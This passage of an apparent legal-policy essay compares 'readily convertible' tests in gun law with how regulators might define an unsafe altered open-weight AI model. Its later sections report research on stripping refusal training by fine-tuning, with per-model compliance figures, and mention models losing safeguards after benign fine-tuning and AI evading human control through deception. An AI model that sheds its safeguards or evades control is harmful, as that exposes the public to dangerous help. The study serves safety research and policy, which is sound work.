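Gorsuch then had to decide whether a buyer could readily convert the kit. A starter gun meets the definition only through the conversion clause, so he compared the kit with the starter gun conversion described in *Mullins*, which took under an hour with everyday tools and no special knowledge. Converting the kit required no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment, so it also met the definition.

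This argument does not use the eight factors. Gorsuch mentioned several of them when he described the rule, but he did not apply or approve the list. The starter gun shows that the law covers anything equally easy to convert, but not whether it also covers something harder, so the decision neither supports nor undermines the six-hour result in the M14 case.

A reference object has an advantage over a list of factors because it sets a level for several factors at once. If a new product is no harder to convert than a starter gun in any respect, nobody has to decide which respect matters most. The method fails when the results are mixed. The imaginary kit that takes ten minutes on a $5,000 machine is quicker to finish than a starter gun but needs far more equipment, so a judge would have to weigh the factors again. A regulator that picked a reference model for AI would have the same difficulty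 with a safeguard whose removal is cheap but requires rare skill.

### Unfinished frames

The rule's provision on frames was harder to defend because the GCA's clause covering "the frame or receiver" of a weapon doesn't mention conversion. Gorsuch again chose an easy example, a plastic Polymer80 pistol frame that a novice can finish in minutes with common tools. He argued that "frame" is also an artifact noun and that an ordinary person would call this object a frame.

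Gorsuch also pointed to the GCA's requirement that makers put a serial number on the frame or receiver of every firearm. Some things the law calls firearms, such as silencers, have no ordinary frame, and ATF has long treated a silencer's outer tube as its frame. He concluded that Congress used the word "frame" loosely enough to include some unfinished and unusual frames. ATF had also regulated certain unfinished frames for decades, and the challengers told the justices that they had no "quarrel" with that practice, which Gorsuch considered close to conceding the case.

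### What the majority left open

The decision does not make every kit a firearm. Some kits lack essential parts or need uncommon equipment and a lot of work. Gorsuch compared the problem to an old puzzle about a heap of sand, which at some point stops being a heap as grains are removed one by one. Similarly, a kit can be so incomplete that it is no longer a readily convertible weapon. He did not try to say where kits reach that point. Under the terms the parties had accepted, one covered product was enough to defeat a facial challenge.

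He also declined to decide how much weight ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions, so the Court has not ruled on the most novel part of the rule. Kavanaugh joined the opinion in full but warned that even a seller acting in good faith might have trouble telling which kits count as firearms.

The challengers had a different worry, that millions of AR-15 owners could face prosecution. The NFA covers a machine gun's receiver as well as the whole weapon, and ATF's regulations give "frame or receiver" the same meaning under both laws. Converting an AR-15 to automatic fire is cheap. If an unfinished frame already counts as a frame, the challengers argued, an ordinary AR-15's receiver might already count as part of a machine gun.

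The government assured the Court that AR-15 receivers do not qualify as machine gun receivers and that ATF had never suggested they did. Gorsuch added that Congress passed the GCA and the NFA at different times, for different problems and in different language, so his reading of the GCA gave ATF no power over AR-15 receivers under the NFA. Separating the two laws this way is in slight tension with ATF's definition of "readily", which applies to both and takes its factors from an NFA case.

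If ease of conversion were the only test, the AR-15 would be a serious candidate for stricter treatment. Its owners are relying instead on the wording of the NFA and the government's stated position. A regulator of open-weight models could expect similar pressure to exempt a model that many people and businesses already use.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas would have rejected both parts of the rule. His argument was stronger on frames than on kits. Congress included language about conversion or assembly in its provisions on weapons, silencers and destructive devices but not in the clause on frames, and courts normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. ATF had made the same argument in a January 2021 court filing, before it changed its position. Gorsuch answered that the clause needed no such language because ordinary speakers already call some unfinished frames "frames".

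Thomas also objected to the provision on jigs. He reproduced ATF's pictures of two unfinished receivers, identical except that one came with a jig and drill bits. He argued that putting tools next to a piece of metal cannot change what the metal is. The majority did not answer this argument because it left jigs for a later case.

Thomas argued that a kit of unfinished parts is no more "something to fight with" than an unformed block of metal. A rifle in pieces needs only reassembly, while a kit needs further work on the parts themselves. He added that starter guns and dismantled rifles usually have working frames, which these kits lack. Gorsuch replied that the GCA does not require a working frame, and that a gun complete except for one easily added screw in its frame would surely be readily convertible.

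Thomas found it hard to reconcile treating kits as firearms with the rest of the law. Other provisions punish people who use a firearm during a violent crime and require travelers to keep firearms unloaded, and neither seems written for unfinished parts. Gorsuch answered that a robber might buy a kit for a planned robbery. He added that a silencer can't be unloaded either, yet Congress expressly made it a firearm.

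The most important disagreement about the standard concerns the starter gun. Thomas considered it an oddity that Congress had added to the definition by name, and thought nobody should generalize from it. If he is right, the starter gun sets no standard for other products. The text better supports Gorsuch. Congress wrote "any weapon (including a starter gun)" and then listed the three criteria, so the natural reading is that a starter gun has to meet one of them like any other weapon.

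Even if the law were ambiguous, Thomas would have ruled for the makers, because courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Court had applied that principle in 1992 to a company that sold a pistol with a kit the buyer could use to make a short-barreled rifle. Gorsuch saw no ambiguity about the products he had discussed, though he acknowledged that some might arise in borderline cases.

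Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedure. He agreed that the rule was lawful as applied to Polymer80's kit and frame, so eight of the nine justices agreed on that point. But he objected to the majority's test, which upheld the rule because some of its applications were lawful. The government had proposed that test in one paragraph of its brief, and nobody had asked the challengers about it at the hearing. Alito feared that people who accuse an agency of exceeding its powers would almost always lose under such a test.

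Thomas illustrated the same danger with an imaginary law that defines a motorcycle as a motor-powered, two-wheeled vehicle with pedals. An agency that declared that the term included any motorized vehicle would obviously be wrong, even though some motorized vehicles are motorcycles.

Gorsuch answered that the challengers had never disputed the government's account of what they had to prove, so the Court would apply that test without deciding whether it was the right one. This is fair to the parties, but it makes the decision firm about very easy conversions while giving little guidance on harder ones. Alito maintained that the decision covered only two products. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, urged readers to consult the opinion itself rather than the dissents. She also suggested that a manufacturer in doubt should ask ATF, and that failing to ask might be evidence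 of a willful violation.

### The rule in late 2026

The rule remains on the books, but a federal judge in Texas found in August 2026 that it violates the Second Amendment, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The judge barred ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions against one company and the members of one gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

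ATF is also reviewing the rule. President Trump ordered a review of gun regulations to protect Second Amendment rights, and ATF has proposed repealing several of them, including its 2023 rule on stabilizing braces for pistols. It has not yet proposed any change to the provisions on frames and kits. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, updated May 7, 2026, lists the frame rule among the "more technically challenging" ones still under legal review. If ATF decides that changes are necessary, it will publish a proposal and invite public comment.

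A separate ATF proposal concerns how long dealers must keep sales records. The 2022 rule ended dealers' permission to destroy records after 20 years. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown, Parsons (2026) warns that the new proposal could hinder about 50,000 crime-gun traces a year.

Selling Polymer80's kit would still require a license if the 2022 rule were repealed, because the justices based their decision on the GCA itself. But repeal would remove the eight-factor definition, the provision on jigs and the exemption for raw castings. Courts would then have to decide the harder cases from the statute, its starter gun example and their own earlier rulings.

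## How do other laws on convertible products draw a sharper line?

ATF's eight factors can leave a company unsure how a court would classify its product. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to settle more of the question in advance. Some laws specify whose skill and which tools count when deciding whether a product is readily convertible. Others set out how a manufacturer must build a product before it can be sold.

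### Britain: an amateur with household tools

Britain's Firearms Act 1982 covers imitation guns that look like real ones, including many that fire blanks. An imitation is readily convertible if someone could convert it without special skill in making or adapting firearms, and without tools beyond those people commonly use for building and maintenance in their own homes. The law then treats the imitation much like the gun it could become.

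Time, expense and the supply of parts count under ATF's definition but not under this one. A conversion would qualify even if it took three weekends with a hand drill, but not if it required an industrial lathe, even for ten minutes. The definition makes this distinction because many people own a drill and very few own a lathe.

The British test would have given clear answers in several of the American cases. The starter gun in *Mullins* would have counted as readily convertible. The welded Thompson and the rebuilt M14 would not have, because each needed a proper workshop, although the US government won both cases. This comparison is hypothetical, because Britain has separate, stricter rules for real machine guns.

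The test also helped William Bewley, a British defendant who appealed against a conviction for having a starting pistol that the prosecution called a prohibited firearm. LCCSA's *R v William Bewley* (2012), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, reports that the Court of Appeal rejected the prosecution's view because converting the pistol required special skill or uncommon tools. A digest entry listed with *Regina v Law* (1999), an earlier firearms appeal, adds that the prosecution had made the pistol fire a pellet only after elaborate preparation. In Britain, therefore, an expert's success in converting a pistol in a laboratory proves little unless an amateur could do the same at home.

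In 2025 the authorities applied the same test to a whole class of products, Turkish-made blank-firing pistols. Adults had been buying them without a license, and criminals had been converting them. The National Crime Agency and the police tested models from four brands (Retay, Ekol, Ceonic and Blow) and concluded that they were readily convertible and therefore illegal. Police then ran an amnesty that February so owners could hand them in.

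Many of those owners presumably thought they had bought something legal. The test is fairly precise, but nobody has to apply it before a sale, and manufacturers have no official approval to rely on. The 1982 Act partly makes up for this with a defense for people who did not know that an imitation was readily convertible and had no reason to suspect it. The amnesty let owners avoid prosecution, but the publicity around it made that defense much harder to use afterward.

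### Canada: "capable of"

Canadian judges supplied the test. The Criminal Code prohibited any firearm "capable of firing bullets in rapid succession" with one pressure of the trigger. The gun in *R. v. Hasselwander*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case, was a semiautomatic Uzi, which could not do this as manufactured. A provincial judge still found it to be a prohibited weapon and ordered it forfeited. Ontario's Court of Appeal sided with the owner.

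The Supreme Court restored the original order, with two judges dissenting. The majority read "capable" to include a gun that someone could convert in a relatively short time with relative ease. This test is shorter than ATF's list but hardly more precise. It keeps time and ease, drops the other six factors, and does not specify who does the work or with what tools. A manufacturer could comply only by making conversion slow and difficult, without knowing how slow or difficult it must be.

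Canada's Parliament later added a firmer rule. Since December 1998, the Criminal Code has prohibited automatic firearms even if someone has altered them to fire one shot at a time. The rule depends on whether the gun was originally automatic, so nobody has to estimate how long it would take to reverse the change. The District of Columbia Circuit did not allow ATF to use a similar rule. The Canadian rule does not cover guns that were semiautomatic from the start, but Canada also prohibits many guns by name.

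### The European Union: rules for the design

The European Union's Directive 2019/69 sets a technical specification for how manufacturers build blank-firing guns, and a gun that does not meet it counts as a firearm. Member states had to put the directive into national law by January 2020.

Most of the specification concerns physical features. The barrel must contain barriers that cannot be removed without ruining the gun, and removing the barrel must seriously damage the rest of the gun. Something inside the gun must prevent it from firing ammunition with a solid projectile. Its main parts must not fit real firearms. An engineer can check nearly all of this before production starts, and national authorities can check it again on a finished sample.

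The directive also requires, more broadly, that nobody be able to convert the gun with ordinary tools. A manufacturer can therefore follow every instruction about the barrel and still fail to comply if an amateur finds another way to convert the gun. This broader requirement makes manufacturers less certain about what complies, but without it they would only have to prevent the conversions that officials had already thought of.

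### California: one type of pistol

California's law concerns a very popular gun, the semiautomatic Glock pistol. A small add-on device, which gun owners call a "Glock switch", makes the pistol fire automatically. The switch was already illegal, but people can now make one on a 3D printer, so legislators turned to the pistols that accept it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1127* (2025) created the category "machinegun-convertible pistol". As codified in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, the definition covers semiautomatic pistols with a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar that a person can readily convert by hand or with common household tools. The conversion must require only fitting a switch, with no further engineering, machining or change to the trigger mechanism. The definition excludes hammer-fired pistols and those with a trigger bar that has both a different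 shape and a shield against the switch.

The definition still uses the word "readily", but its other terms are specific enough that less depends on how that word is interpreted. Even "common household tools" has a definition, which legislators borrowed from the state's rules for testing gun locks. The California Department of Justice's *Text of Proposed Regulations* lists, among other tools, 8-to-10-inch screwdrivers, a 12-inch hacksaw, a 16-ounce hammer, a 16-inch crowbar and a 9.6-volt cordless drill. Californians can look up which tools count instead of having to consider what people keep at home, as British judges do.

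The definition measures only the work of fitting the switch and assumes the user already has one. This departs sharply from American case law, in which a gun owner could win because the missing parts were hard to find. The assumption is reasonable because anyone with a 3D printer can make a switch, but it would be less reasonable if switches were rare.

Legislators also specified in the definition that a notch or other piece of plastic molded into the rear of the frame does not prevent ready conversion. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape the law by adding one, and nobody has to argue about how long it would take to defeat.

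The consequences are fairly light. According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 27595*, licensed dealers have not been allowed to sell these pistols since July 1, 2026. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1,000 and a second up to $5,000, with possible loss of the dealer's license. A third is a misdemeanor, and the dealer loses the license. Dealers may still sell to the police and sell stock they received before 2026. Private owners may keep their pistols and sell them to each other through a dealer.

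California gives dealers a fixed test for what they can sell, but manufacturers have a vaguer duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127 (Gabriel)* (2025) explains that the bill expanded the "reasonable controls" required of gun companies to include reasonable steps to prevent people from fitting and using switches. A company could redesign its pistol to fall outside the definition and still face a lawsuit claiming that it had not done enough.

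### Glock's redesign

Supporters of the bill wanted manufacturers to change their pistols. In *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, the gun-control group Everytown stressed that companies could resume retail sales once switches no longer worked on their guns.

California normally requires new handgun models to have certain safety features before it adds them to its roster of approved handguns. Older models already on the roster don't need these features, but a redesigned one ordinarily would. AB 1127 waives two of them if the manufacturer changes only what made the pistol convertible and submits it to an approved laboratory before January 1, 2027. The laboratory runs the usual roster tests. The bill does not require it to try fitting a switch, so a pistol can return to the roster without anyone officially confirming that the redesign works.

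Glock began to change its pistol line within weeks of the bill becoming law. On October 20, 2025, Lenny Magill, who runs one of the largest Glock retailers, announced that Glock would discontinue nearly all its older pistols in favor of a "V Series". Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* reports that he expected the new models to stop the switch from working, though he called this speculation.

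California's sales ban was probably not the only reason for Glock's redesign. The Shooting Wire, a trade publication, pointed out that Glock had few sales to lose in California and was also facing lawsuits from states and cities including New Jersey, Minnesota, Chicago and Baltimore. If that is right, the threat of damages mattered at least as much as the ban.

The redesign may not have worked for long. *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, an article on a concealed-carry website, cites reports that people had already built switches for the new pistols. The article adds "if true" and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence that the redesign failed. It also doesn't establish whether the new switches are as cheap and easy to fit as the old ones, which is what matters under a conversion standard.

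Even a proven failure would not necessarily bring the V Series under the sales ban. The definition excludes any pistol without a cruciform trigger bar, even if a new switch converts it easily. A pistol that kept such a bar could become illegal to sell as soon as somebody published a design for a switch that fit it, even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

### The lawsuits so far

The federal government sued California on the day the state's ban on sales of Glock-style handguns began. *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had threatened to sue. The suit also seeks to stop the state from enforcing its handgun roster, according to *DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns* (2026).

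Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block California's Glock ban immediately. Edwards (2026), in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, quotes her order at length on a gun-rights site and disagrees with it. She accepted that there "may be merit" in the claim that the law unlawfully restricts access to Glocks. But she doubted the government's use of a statute on patterns of misconduct by law enforcement, which it had not used this way before. She also found no proof of irreparable harm, partly because people could still own the pistols and get them through private sales, so the law's limited reach helped California keep it in force.

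In August, California was still arguing that its Glock ban did not implicate the Second Amendment (Edwards, 2026, *California AG Again Claims Second Amendment 'Not Implicated' by Glock Ban*). No court had yet made a final ruling on that argument.

Similar laws in two other states have had opposite results. On September 30, 2026, Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban in a suit by Glock and a gun industry group. Her main objection, quoted by Hutchison (2026) in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, was that the state had not adequately explained why it would restrict a pistol made on October 1 but not an identical one made the day before. ATF had also used a cutoff date for the KG-9. A different judge left Maryland's law in effect, according to Edwards (2026) in *Federal Judge Keeps Maryland's Glock Ban in Place for Now*. Both rulings are early, so neither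 settles whether a state may restrict a pistol because it is easy to convert.

### Radio scanners and reprogramming

The closest precedent for software comes from radio. Hobbyists use scanners to listen to police, aircraft and other radio traffic, and early mobile phone calls were just as easy to overhear. In 1996 a Florida couple used a scanner to record a call between Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, and other Republican leaders.

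In 1992, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, to stop approving scanners that could receive cellular calls or that the user could "readily" alter to receive them. The FCC's rule, 47 CFR 15.121, defines the word with examples. A scanner is readily alterable if the user can add cellular reception by changing a simple component, replacing a plug-in chip, or reprogramming a chip, whether with special access codes or from a personal computer.

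In the reprogramming example, the FCC was concerned with the effort required of the ordinary user, not of the expert who discovers the codes. A skilled engineer might need months to find them, but everyone else then only has to type them in, which is a ready alteration under the rule.

The rule also requires the manufacturer to make the relevant circuits inaccessible, so that an attempt to modify the scanner will probably stop it from working. An open-weight model could hardly meet a condition like that, since people download it to change it.

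Manufacturers must show that a scanner complies before they sell it. In their application for approval, they must assess how vulnerable the scanner is to modification and describe the features that prevent it. The scanner must also carry a warning label. Anyone who later modifies a scanner to receive cellular calls counts as its manufacturer, so they are responsible for it too.

### Fair notice and evasion

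| Law | Who tests, and when | Assumed user and tools | How a manufacturer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1982 | Police and expert witnesses, usually after sale | No gunmaking skill, tools common in home maintenance | Make conversion depend on a gunsmith or a workshop |
| Canada, 1993 | Courts, on expert evidence | Neither defined | Make conversion slow and difficult, with no set level |
| European Union, 2019 | National authorities | Ordinary tools, user not defined | Meet the technical specification |
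| California, 2025 | Courts in a dispute, with no required switch test | A person with a switch, bare hands or listed tools | Change the trigger design and return to the roster |
| FCC scanner rule | Manufacturer and FCC approval process, before sale | The ordinary user, including one with a computer | Lock the circuits and document the protection |

California gives manufacturers the clearest notice, because an engineer can tell from a drawing whether a pistol has a cruciform trigger bar. The European specification is nearly as clear. To apply the British test, someone has to attempt the conversion, but a company can hire an amateur to try it. The Canadian reading leaves a company about as uncertain as ATF's definition does.

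However, companies can generally evade a rule about a named feature much more easily than a test based on what an amateur can achieve. The trigger-bar requirement would allow a new pistol that was just as easy to convert but worked differently inside, while the British test would cover any equally convertible imitation firearm, whatever its internal design.

Redesigning a product to avoid a rule can be what lawmakers intended, as when California's legislators wanted Glock to change its pistol. The problem arises when a new design complies with a rule's wording without making conversion any harder. The European and FCC rules deal with this best because they name features a manufacturer can check and also prohibit products that users can still alter easily. The FCC states that its list of examples is incomplete, so a company cannot argue that a new method of alteration is allowed because the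 list omits it.

A fixed test loses some accuracy. Britain's doesn't consider how long a conversion takes, and California's doesn't consider how hard it is to get a switch, so each will sometimes classify a product in a way that poorly reflects its danger. ATF's factors can account for such things and may give a better answer in unusual cases. But manufacturers have to decide what to build before any judge has seen it, so a slightly inaccurate answer they know in advance is often more useful to them than a better one years later.

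Fixed tests also become outdated. California's list specifies a 9.6-volt cordless drill, but many household drills now run on 18 volts or more, so the state has to amend its regulations to reflect current tools. The British wording needs no amendment because it refers to whatever tools people commonly use at home, but this makes it less predictable. If 3D printers become as common in British homes as drills, a blank-firing pistol that is legal today could come to count as a firearm without any change to the pistol or the law.

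## What would count as the unsafe version of a model?

Gun laws differ on how much work counts as a ready conversion, but anyone can check whether a finished conversion worked by firing the gun. An engineer can check an altered radio scanner almost as simply, by tuning it to a phone call.

An altered language model only produces text, and the same paragraph about viruses could help with homework or a weapons program. A regulator therefore has to define the unsafe version of a model before anyone can measure the cost of producing it. The definition could cover any model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, or only one that also has a hazardous capability.

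### Models that never refused

Refusal is easy to test because a regulator can send a model a list of dangerous requests and count how many it answers, without knowing whether the answers are correct. But developers usually add refusal training late, and many models never get any. If somebody asks a student's model for writing fairy tales how to make a nerve agent, it will produce nonsense instead of refusing, so a refusal test would count it as unsafe before anyone had altered it.

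Large companies release such models too. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested eleven models from Meta's Llama-3 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, answered about 74 percent of dangerous biology requests as Alibaba released it. Meta's largest, about 800 times the size, answered 3 percent. Refusal rates alone are not enough to judge which model is more dangerous, because the small model also did much worse on a multiple-choice biology test. It got 51 percent of the questions right, where guessing would score about 25 percent, and the large model got 85 percent.

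A refusal test can also miss a dangerous model. Someone could alter a model to answer questions about one weapon but leave its other refusals in place, and it would still do well on a general list of harmful requests. Developers also train models to refuse many requests that have nothing to do with mass harm, such as those for explicit fiction, and a law on biological weapons has little reason to cover a novelist who removes those refusals.

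### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI estimated it by giving each model two kinds of test.

The first test consisted of open-ended requests for help with attacks: 283 on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on hacking. Another AI model judged whether each reply complied. The second used a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to such attacks. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers multiplied the share of requests a model complied with by the share of questions it got right, so a model that knows a great deal but refuses every request scores zero. They then removed the safeguards and repeated the tests.

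The table shows the biology results before and after the researchers fine-tuned each model to comply. The scores are products of the study's rounded figures, so some gaps are off by 0.01.

| Model | Requests answered as released | Requests answered once altered | Score as released | Score once altered | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
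| Llama, 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
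| Qwen, 72 billion | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

In both families the gap is much wider for the largest models than for the smallest. Large models contain more knowledge, so an altered version can reveal more. In the Qwen family, the released versions of the large models also refused more often. Most of the Llama models scored close to zero as released, regardless of size, so a regulator who tested only those versions would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion.

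Removing the safeguards had little effect on the models' knowledge. The largest Llama answered 85 percent of the biology questions correctly both before and after. This supports the comparison between refusal training and the obstacle in a starter gun. Fine-tuning did make the models somewhat worse at ordinary trivia questions, though the largest declined least. A second method of removing the safeguards caused almost no such decline.

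The gap doesn't widen at every step. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scores higher than the 8-billion one after alteration, but it has a smaller gap because it already answered 18 percent of the requests when released. A rule based on the size of the gap would therefore reward developers for weak safeguards. The regulator should look at how dangerous the altered version is. The gap still shows how much a test of the released version would understate that danger.

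Some models also lost their safeguards by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama on 50 examples with only safe answers, the share of dangerous biology requests it answered rose from 3 to 60 percent. People don't convert starter guns into pistols by accident, but a business that adapts a model to its own work could produce an unsafe version without meaning to. A definition based on what the altered model can do would cover this case, unlike one based on the user's intention.

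The scores don't directly measure danger. A model that guessed at random and never refused would score about 0.25 without any knowledge of the subject, so the smallest altered models are closer to harmless than their scores suggest. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may be worse at real dangerous tasks than at harmless questions about the same subject, in which case the scores overstate the danger. They studied only two model families, both now old, with ordinary refusal training. The study is good evidence that the released versions contain hidden knowledge, but weak evidence that any of these models could help someone build a weapon.

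### Defining a hazardous capability

A better test would pair realistic requests with answers that experts have checked. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk. A regulator could keep the questions secret, but then developers could not run the test before deciding whether to release a model. Gun companies have a similar complaint about ATF's factors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the passing level and the kinds of task, and have a confidential tester run the questions before release.

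The regulator also has to decide what to compare the model with. A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives no more help than a library would. The usual answer is to count only the extra help, for example by giving one group of people the altered model and another group only the internet, and comparing how far each gets on a harmless task of similar difficulty. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they measure what matters to regulators. Multiple-choice tests are better suited to ruling out dangerous ability, since a model that can't pass one is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work.

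Users can also add capabilities to a model, as well as uncover existing ones. Evo, a model for designing DNA sequences, is an early example. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US government that less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

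A rule could define the unsafe version of a model to include any hazardous capability that a user can unlock or add for less than the cost limit, counting the cost of finding the data. Gun law similarly considers how much work a conversion takes, whether the person is unblocking a starter gun or finishing a kit. A definition that included everything a user could ever add would cover every model, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything. If the definition included only what refusal training had hidden, a developer could avoid the rule by leaving one small, easily obtained dataset out of training.

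### Weapon or tool?

In *VanDerStok*, the majority first asked whether a kit was a "weapon," judging mainly by its intended purpose. That test would be hard for a general-purpose model to meet.

Developers make general-purpose models to answer questions, write software and summarize documents, and people mostly use them that way. No chatbot is named for use as a weapon, as the "Buy Build Shoot" gun kit was. In comments to the government on open-weight models, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, reported that Dell and Wells Fargo were starting to use them for internal coding and for managing company knowledge. It also reported that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 100 million times by December 2023.

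A chatbot with its safeguards removed is still useful for everyday work such as drafting emails, whereas a converted starter gun is good for little except shooting. Some people have ordinary reasons to want the safeguards gone. Companies that build products on these models told CDT that the built-in safeguards made it harder to stress-test their applications and to add safety checks suited to them.

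The best evidence for the other side is the starter gun, which Congress counted as a weapon even though its maker intends it for starting races. An object's ordinary purpose therefore can't settle whether it counts as a weapon if someone can easily make it lethal. If an altered model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it might do more harm than any gun, and it would be strange for lawmakers to overlook that because the model also drafts emails. Some altered models are also intended for harm, such as one that someone fine-tunes on attack plans and advertises to attackers.

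Under the GCA's wording, the case for calling a general-purpose model a tool is stronger. A starter gun is at least a kind of gun, while a model built for attackers is little evidence of what the general-purpose model it came from is. But this argument is about a single word in one statute. The FCC's scanner rule covers an ordinary radio because of what it can receive, without requiring anyone to call it a weapon. People who write definitions for AI have generally focused on capabilities too.

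### Executive Order 14110: "easily modified"

The US government came closest to adopting a conversion standard for AI in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general model that people adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" comes from export controls, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

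To meet the definition, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of weights, and usefulness in many contexts. It also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
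- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

The definition therefore required a hazardous capability, so a harmless model that refused no requests would not have met it. The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" covered capabilities that a user added, as with Evo, as well as those that refusal training had hidden. But the requirement for tens of billions of weights excluded small specialized models, including many of the biology models that people worried about.

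The order went further than gun law does. A model met its definition even if the developer supplied safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the dangerous capability, no matter how hard those safeguards were to remove. Under a "readily convertible" standard, a developer would get credit for making them nearly impossible to remove. Under the order, only keeping the capability out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data, could have made a difference, and then only if nobody could easily put it back.

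The order didn't define "easily", list factors for judging it, or give an example comparable to the starter gun. This was unlikely to matter much while the order was in force, because the reporting duties relied on a temporary computing threshold instead. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company could check that number from its own records, so nobody had to decide how easily someone could modify the model. The duties were also modest, requiring companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found.

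President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). No court ever interpreted its phrase "easily modified".

### What NTIA concluded

The order also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, to study models whose weights are widely available. In July 2024, NTIA reported that the evidence did not justify restricting the release of weights at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it regularly, and keep the ability to act if the risks grew.

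NTIA's chapter on risk, *Public Safety*, found that people with direct access to a model's weights can remove its safety features with far less money and knowledge than training a new model takes. If the unsafe version were simply a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, these findings would have been enough to support a rule.

NTIA was unsure how much harm the altered models would add, including how much more people could learn about weapons from them than from closed models or search engines. Information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker, since making a pathogen or a toxin also takes equipment and laboratory skill. Hackers already had free tools and might not switch to the altered models. NTIA also saw security benefits in open weights, which firms can use to build cyber defenses.

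A definition of hazardous capability should compare a model with what is already available, as NTIA did in 2024, but the result of that comparison goes out of date quickly. NTIA stated that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those models were closed, but developers of open models have tended to catch up within a year or so, which makes NTIA's conclusion too old to rely on.

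### California's SB 1047 and its "derivatives"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also covered their "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, altered or lightly fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software.

A copy with its refusal training removed would still have counted as a derivative of the original model. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if either posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This would have made altered versions part of the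 safety assessment without using a word like "readily".

Ease of conversion would still have mattered, because a developer could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care with a safeguard that hobbyists can remove in an afternoon. But the bill left that to be argued case by case and set a clear limit only for heavy modification. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on the developer's duties. Removing refusals costs far less, so responsibility for an ordinary altered copy would have stayed with the original developer.

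The final bill also required the developer to be able to shut down the models and derivatives it controlled, a duty that did not cover copies of open weights on other people's computers. Newsom's main objection was that a rule based on size and cost would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous.

### The European Union: lighter rules until a model is powerful

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose" models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source license, along with information about its architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models.

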